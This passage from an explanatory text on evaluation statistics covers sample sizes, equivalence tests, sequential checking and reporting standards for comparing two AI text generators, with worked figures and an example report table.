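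*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) used results from Netflix's past experiments to find which rule for adopting changes would bring the largest total gain. If changes cost nothing, the best threshold for a one-sided p-value was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05, and requiring 0.05 could lose nearly 80% of the gains. A threshold of 0.05 was right if a change cost about a year's work by several engineers, or if the company weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), based on experiments at eBay, also recommends deriving the threshold from earlier tests.

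A published claim that A is better has to meet a different standard, because other people will build on it and may have different costs and inputs. Manski (2019) notes in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* that decision makers often see only the researchers' conclusions, not the data. If a paper reports only "no significant difference", these readers can't pick the higher scorer, so the paper should also give both rates and the interval for the gap.

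Evaluators need to measure safety failures separately because they can matter far more than ordinary ones. Suppose A's success rate is one point higher, but A gives harmful answers 0.2% of the time and B only 0.1%. If each harmful answer does as much extra damage as ten ordinary failures, the additional harm cancels A's advantage. With 1,000 outputs each, the evaluator would expect two harmful answers from A and one from B, too small a difference to base a choice on. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% with 80% power takes about 23,500 outputs per generator.

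### Showing that two generators are nearly equal

An evaluator may want to show that a cheaper generator is as good as the current one. For a one-point margin, the equivalence test described earlier requires the 90% interval for the gap to lie entirely between −1 and +1 points.

The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured gap. If the true gap is zero, measured gaps can miss on either side, so 80% power allows a 10% chance of missing on each. That takes another 1.28 standard errors. The margin therefore has to equal 2.93 standard errors, which gives

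n = 2.93² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 42,800 outputs per generator

If the true gap is half a point, the nearer edge of the margin is half a point away, and the test needs more outputs, about 124,000 per generator. Using the same inputs for both generators helps as much as it does for detecting a gap. With a true gap of zero, the test needs about 21,400 shared inputs if the disagreement rate is 25%, and about 4,300 if it is 5%.

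Someone who only wants to save money can test whether the cheaper generator is worse by one percentage point or more. If the two are equally good, ruling that out takes about 30,900 outputs per generator. This is fewer than testing for a difference in either direction would take, because the test doesn't need to detect whether the cheaper generator is better.

Published claims of equality seldom meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines 16 claims that a compressed model performed about as well as the original. None had set a margin in advance or came with question-by-question results for the relevant tasks. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation data. In about 71% of them, the data could not show either that the models differed or that they were within two points of each other. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons,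 but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

The numbers of questions in Singh's tables are too low for their stated purpose. The formula uses 0.84 where a true gap of zero requires 1.28, so the tests would have 60% power instead of 80%. With a two-point margin and typical disagreement, a comparison on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, would need about 3,000 questions instead of Singh's 2,164.

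A claim of equivalence also means little without its margin. *NOLLI* (2026) reports that 12 models do equally well on its English and Korean puzzles, within a margin of ten points. For four of these models, a paired test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points. Both results are correct, but a user who cares about a three-point difference should not treat the two languages as equal.

### When one point matters

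At a million outputs a day, a one-point gap means 10,000 more or fewer adequate outputs a day. Choosing a generator after rating 1,000 outputs from each has an expected loss of 0.33 points, or 3,300 adequate outputs a day, so a larger evaluation could be worth paying for. At 100 outputs a day, a one-point gap is one adequate output a day, and the 2,600 hours of rating would almost certainly cost more than they could save.

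Small gains also add up. Suppose a developer tries 30 changes, each equally likely to raise or lower the success rate by one point, and tests each on 1,000 outputs per version. Keeping every change that scores higher raises the success rate by about 5.2 points on average. Keeping only statistically significant improvements raises it by about 0.9 points, because nearly all the good changes fail the test along with the bad ones. The developer can't tell which of the accepted changes helped, but can check their combined effect, because detecting a five-point gap between the first and last versions takes about 1,560 outputs from each.

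Small gains can matter more when success rates are high. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of the remaining errors, just as going from 80% to 81% does. They argue that as systems improve, much of a benchmark's value will come from measuring such gains, so benchmarks have to become much harder or much larger.

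They estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as much data. For independent samples, the formula gives only about 12 times as much, or 300,000 outputs per generator instead of 24,600, because the variance of the scores is about eight times smaller near 98%.

Two improvements that each cut the failure rate by 5% may not be equally valuable. At a million outputs a day, raising the success rate from 80% to 81% prevents 10,000 failures a day, while raising it from 98% to 98.1% prevents 1,000. The smaller step matters more when one failure ruins a long task. If an agent has to get 100 independent steps right, raising its success rate per step from 98% to 98.1% raises its chance of finishing from 13.3% to 14.7%.

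### Live experiments

A company with many users can compare generators by randomly assigning users to them and measuring what the users do. Netflix tests changes to its service this way. Sudijono and colleagues report that a typical test there involves several million users, a number the company sets using power calculations. They find that running many more, much smaller tests would bring larger total gains if tests cost nothing.

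For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, collecting 78,500 outcomes would take about two hours. The test should run longer than that, because people may ask different questions in the evening or at the weekend. If some people have many conversations, the evaluator should also count users instead of conversations, because conversations with the same person are not independent.

The main weakness is that users don't judge every answer adequate or inadequate, so the company has to rely on signs such as a thumbs-up, a repeated question or a cancelled subscription. These signs can miss errors that users don't notice. Users may also give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that sounds confident and withhold one from a correct refusal. If such reactions favour one generator, adding users won't correct the bias.

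Even an unbiased sign of success, such as a thumbs-up, can make the gap harder to detect. Suppose only one in ten additional adequate answers changes whether a user gives a thumbs-up. A one-point gap in success rates then becomes a 0.1-point gap in thumbs-up rates. If about half of users give a thumbs-up, detecting that gap takes about 3.9 million users per generator. Live experiments are therefore a good way to learn whether a change affects what users do, but finding out whether answers are correct still requires ratings.

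### Checking the results as they come in

Checking the ratings as they arrive and stopping as soon as the difference is significant makes a false positive more likely. Each check is another chance for luck to push the gap over the threshold, and stopping makes that result final. For two equally good generators, the usual 5% test gives a false positive 14% of the time if the evaluator checks at five evenly spaced points, and 19% of the time with ten. With unlimited checks, a false positive would eventually occur every time.

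If the evaluator plans the number of checks in advance, a stricter threshold at each one keeps the false-positive rate at 5%. With one check halfway and one at the end, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.18 standard errors. For 80% power to detect a one-point gap near 50%, the evaluation must then be able to run to 43,500 outputs per generator. How many it uses on average depends on the true gap:

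| True gap | Average outputs per generator, with one early check | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 42,900 | 39,200 |
| 1 point | 33,400 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 22,300 | 39,200 |

The early check saves nearly half the ratings if the gap is twice as large as planned for, but requires about 9% more ratings if there is no gap.

Leaderboards have no planned end, so they need a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. Kotawala uses one that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, which grows when disagreements favour one model more than chance would predict and shrinks otherwise. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can declare a difference as soon as it does.

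This freedom requires many more questions when the gap is small. Kotawala found that it multiplied the number needed by 2.15 for a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro. At that ratio, a one-point gap with a 25% disagreement rate would take about 42,000 shared inputs instead of 19,600. Some evaluations still end much sooner than they would under a fixed plan. In simulations with a true gap of 2.4 points, the fixed plan needed 2,362 questions, while the test stopped after anywhere from about 1,000 to 5,000.

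### A model report

Suppose A and B answer the same 1,000 inputs, with success on 500 and 490 of them, and disagree on 25%. Before the evaluation, the evaluator decided to run one paired test at the end and to treat gaps under one point as unimportant. Kotawala recommends publishing the smallest detectable gap and the required number of inputs alongside the measured gap. Singh adds the margin, the disagreements and the result for each input. A report that follows both would contain:

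| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluation set | 1,000 shared inputs, one output per generator for each |
| Measured rates | A 50.0%, B 49.0% |
| Disagreements | 250 inputs: 130 only A adequate, 120 only B adequate |
| Measured gap | 1.0 point in favour of A |
| 95% interval for the gap | −2.1 to +4.1 points |
| McNemar's test | p = 0.57 |
| Smallest detectable gap | 4.4 points |
| Inputs needed to detect a one-point gap | 19,600 |
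| Equivalence within one point | Not shown (90% interval −1.6 to +3.6 points) |

The report should also describe where the inputs came from, who or what rated the outputs, and the rule for counting an output as adequate. Singh found that changing only how a program extracted the final answers raised one model's score on a set of math problems from 23% to 57%.

The evaluator could justifiably report, "A scored one point higher on these inputs, but the evaluation was too small to show which generator has the higher success rate. A could be about four points better or about two points worse." The evaluator can add that the company will use A because the two cost the same. With this design, the expected loss from picking the generator with the higher score is at most 0.27 points, whatever the true gap is.

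The report should include how often the two generators' results disagree, because the confidence interval depends on it. At a 5% disagreement rate, the interval would run from −0.4 to +2.4 points, and the smallest detectable gap would be 2.0 points. Publishing the result for each input also lets others extend the evaluation, but anyone who adds inputs because the first result was inconclusive needs a test that accounts for having already tested the data once.
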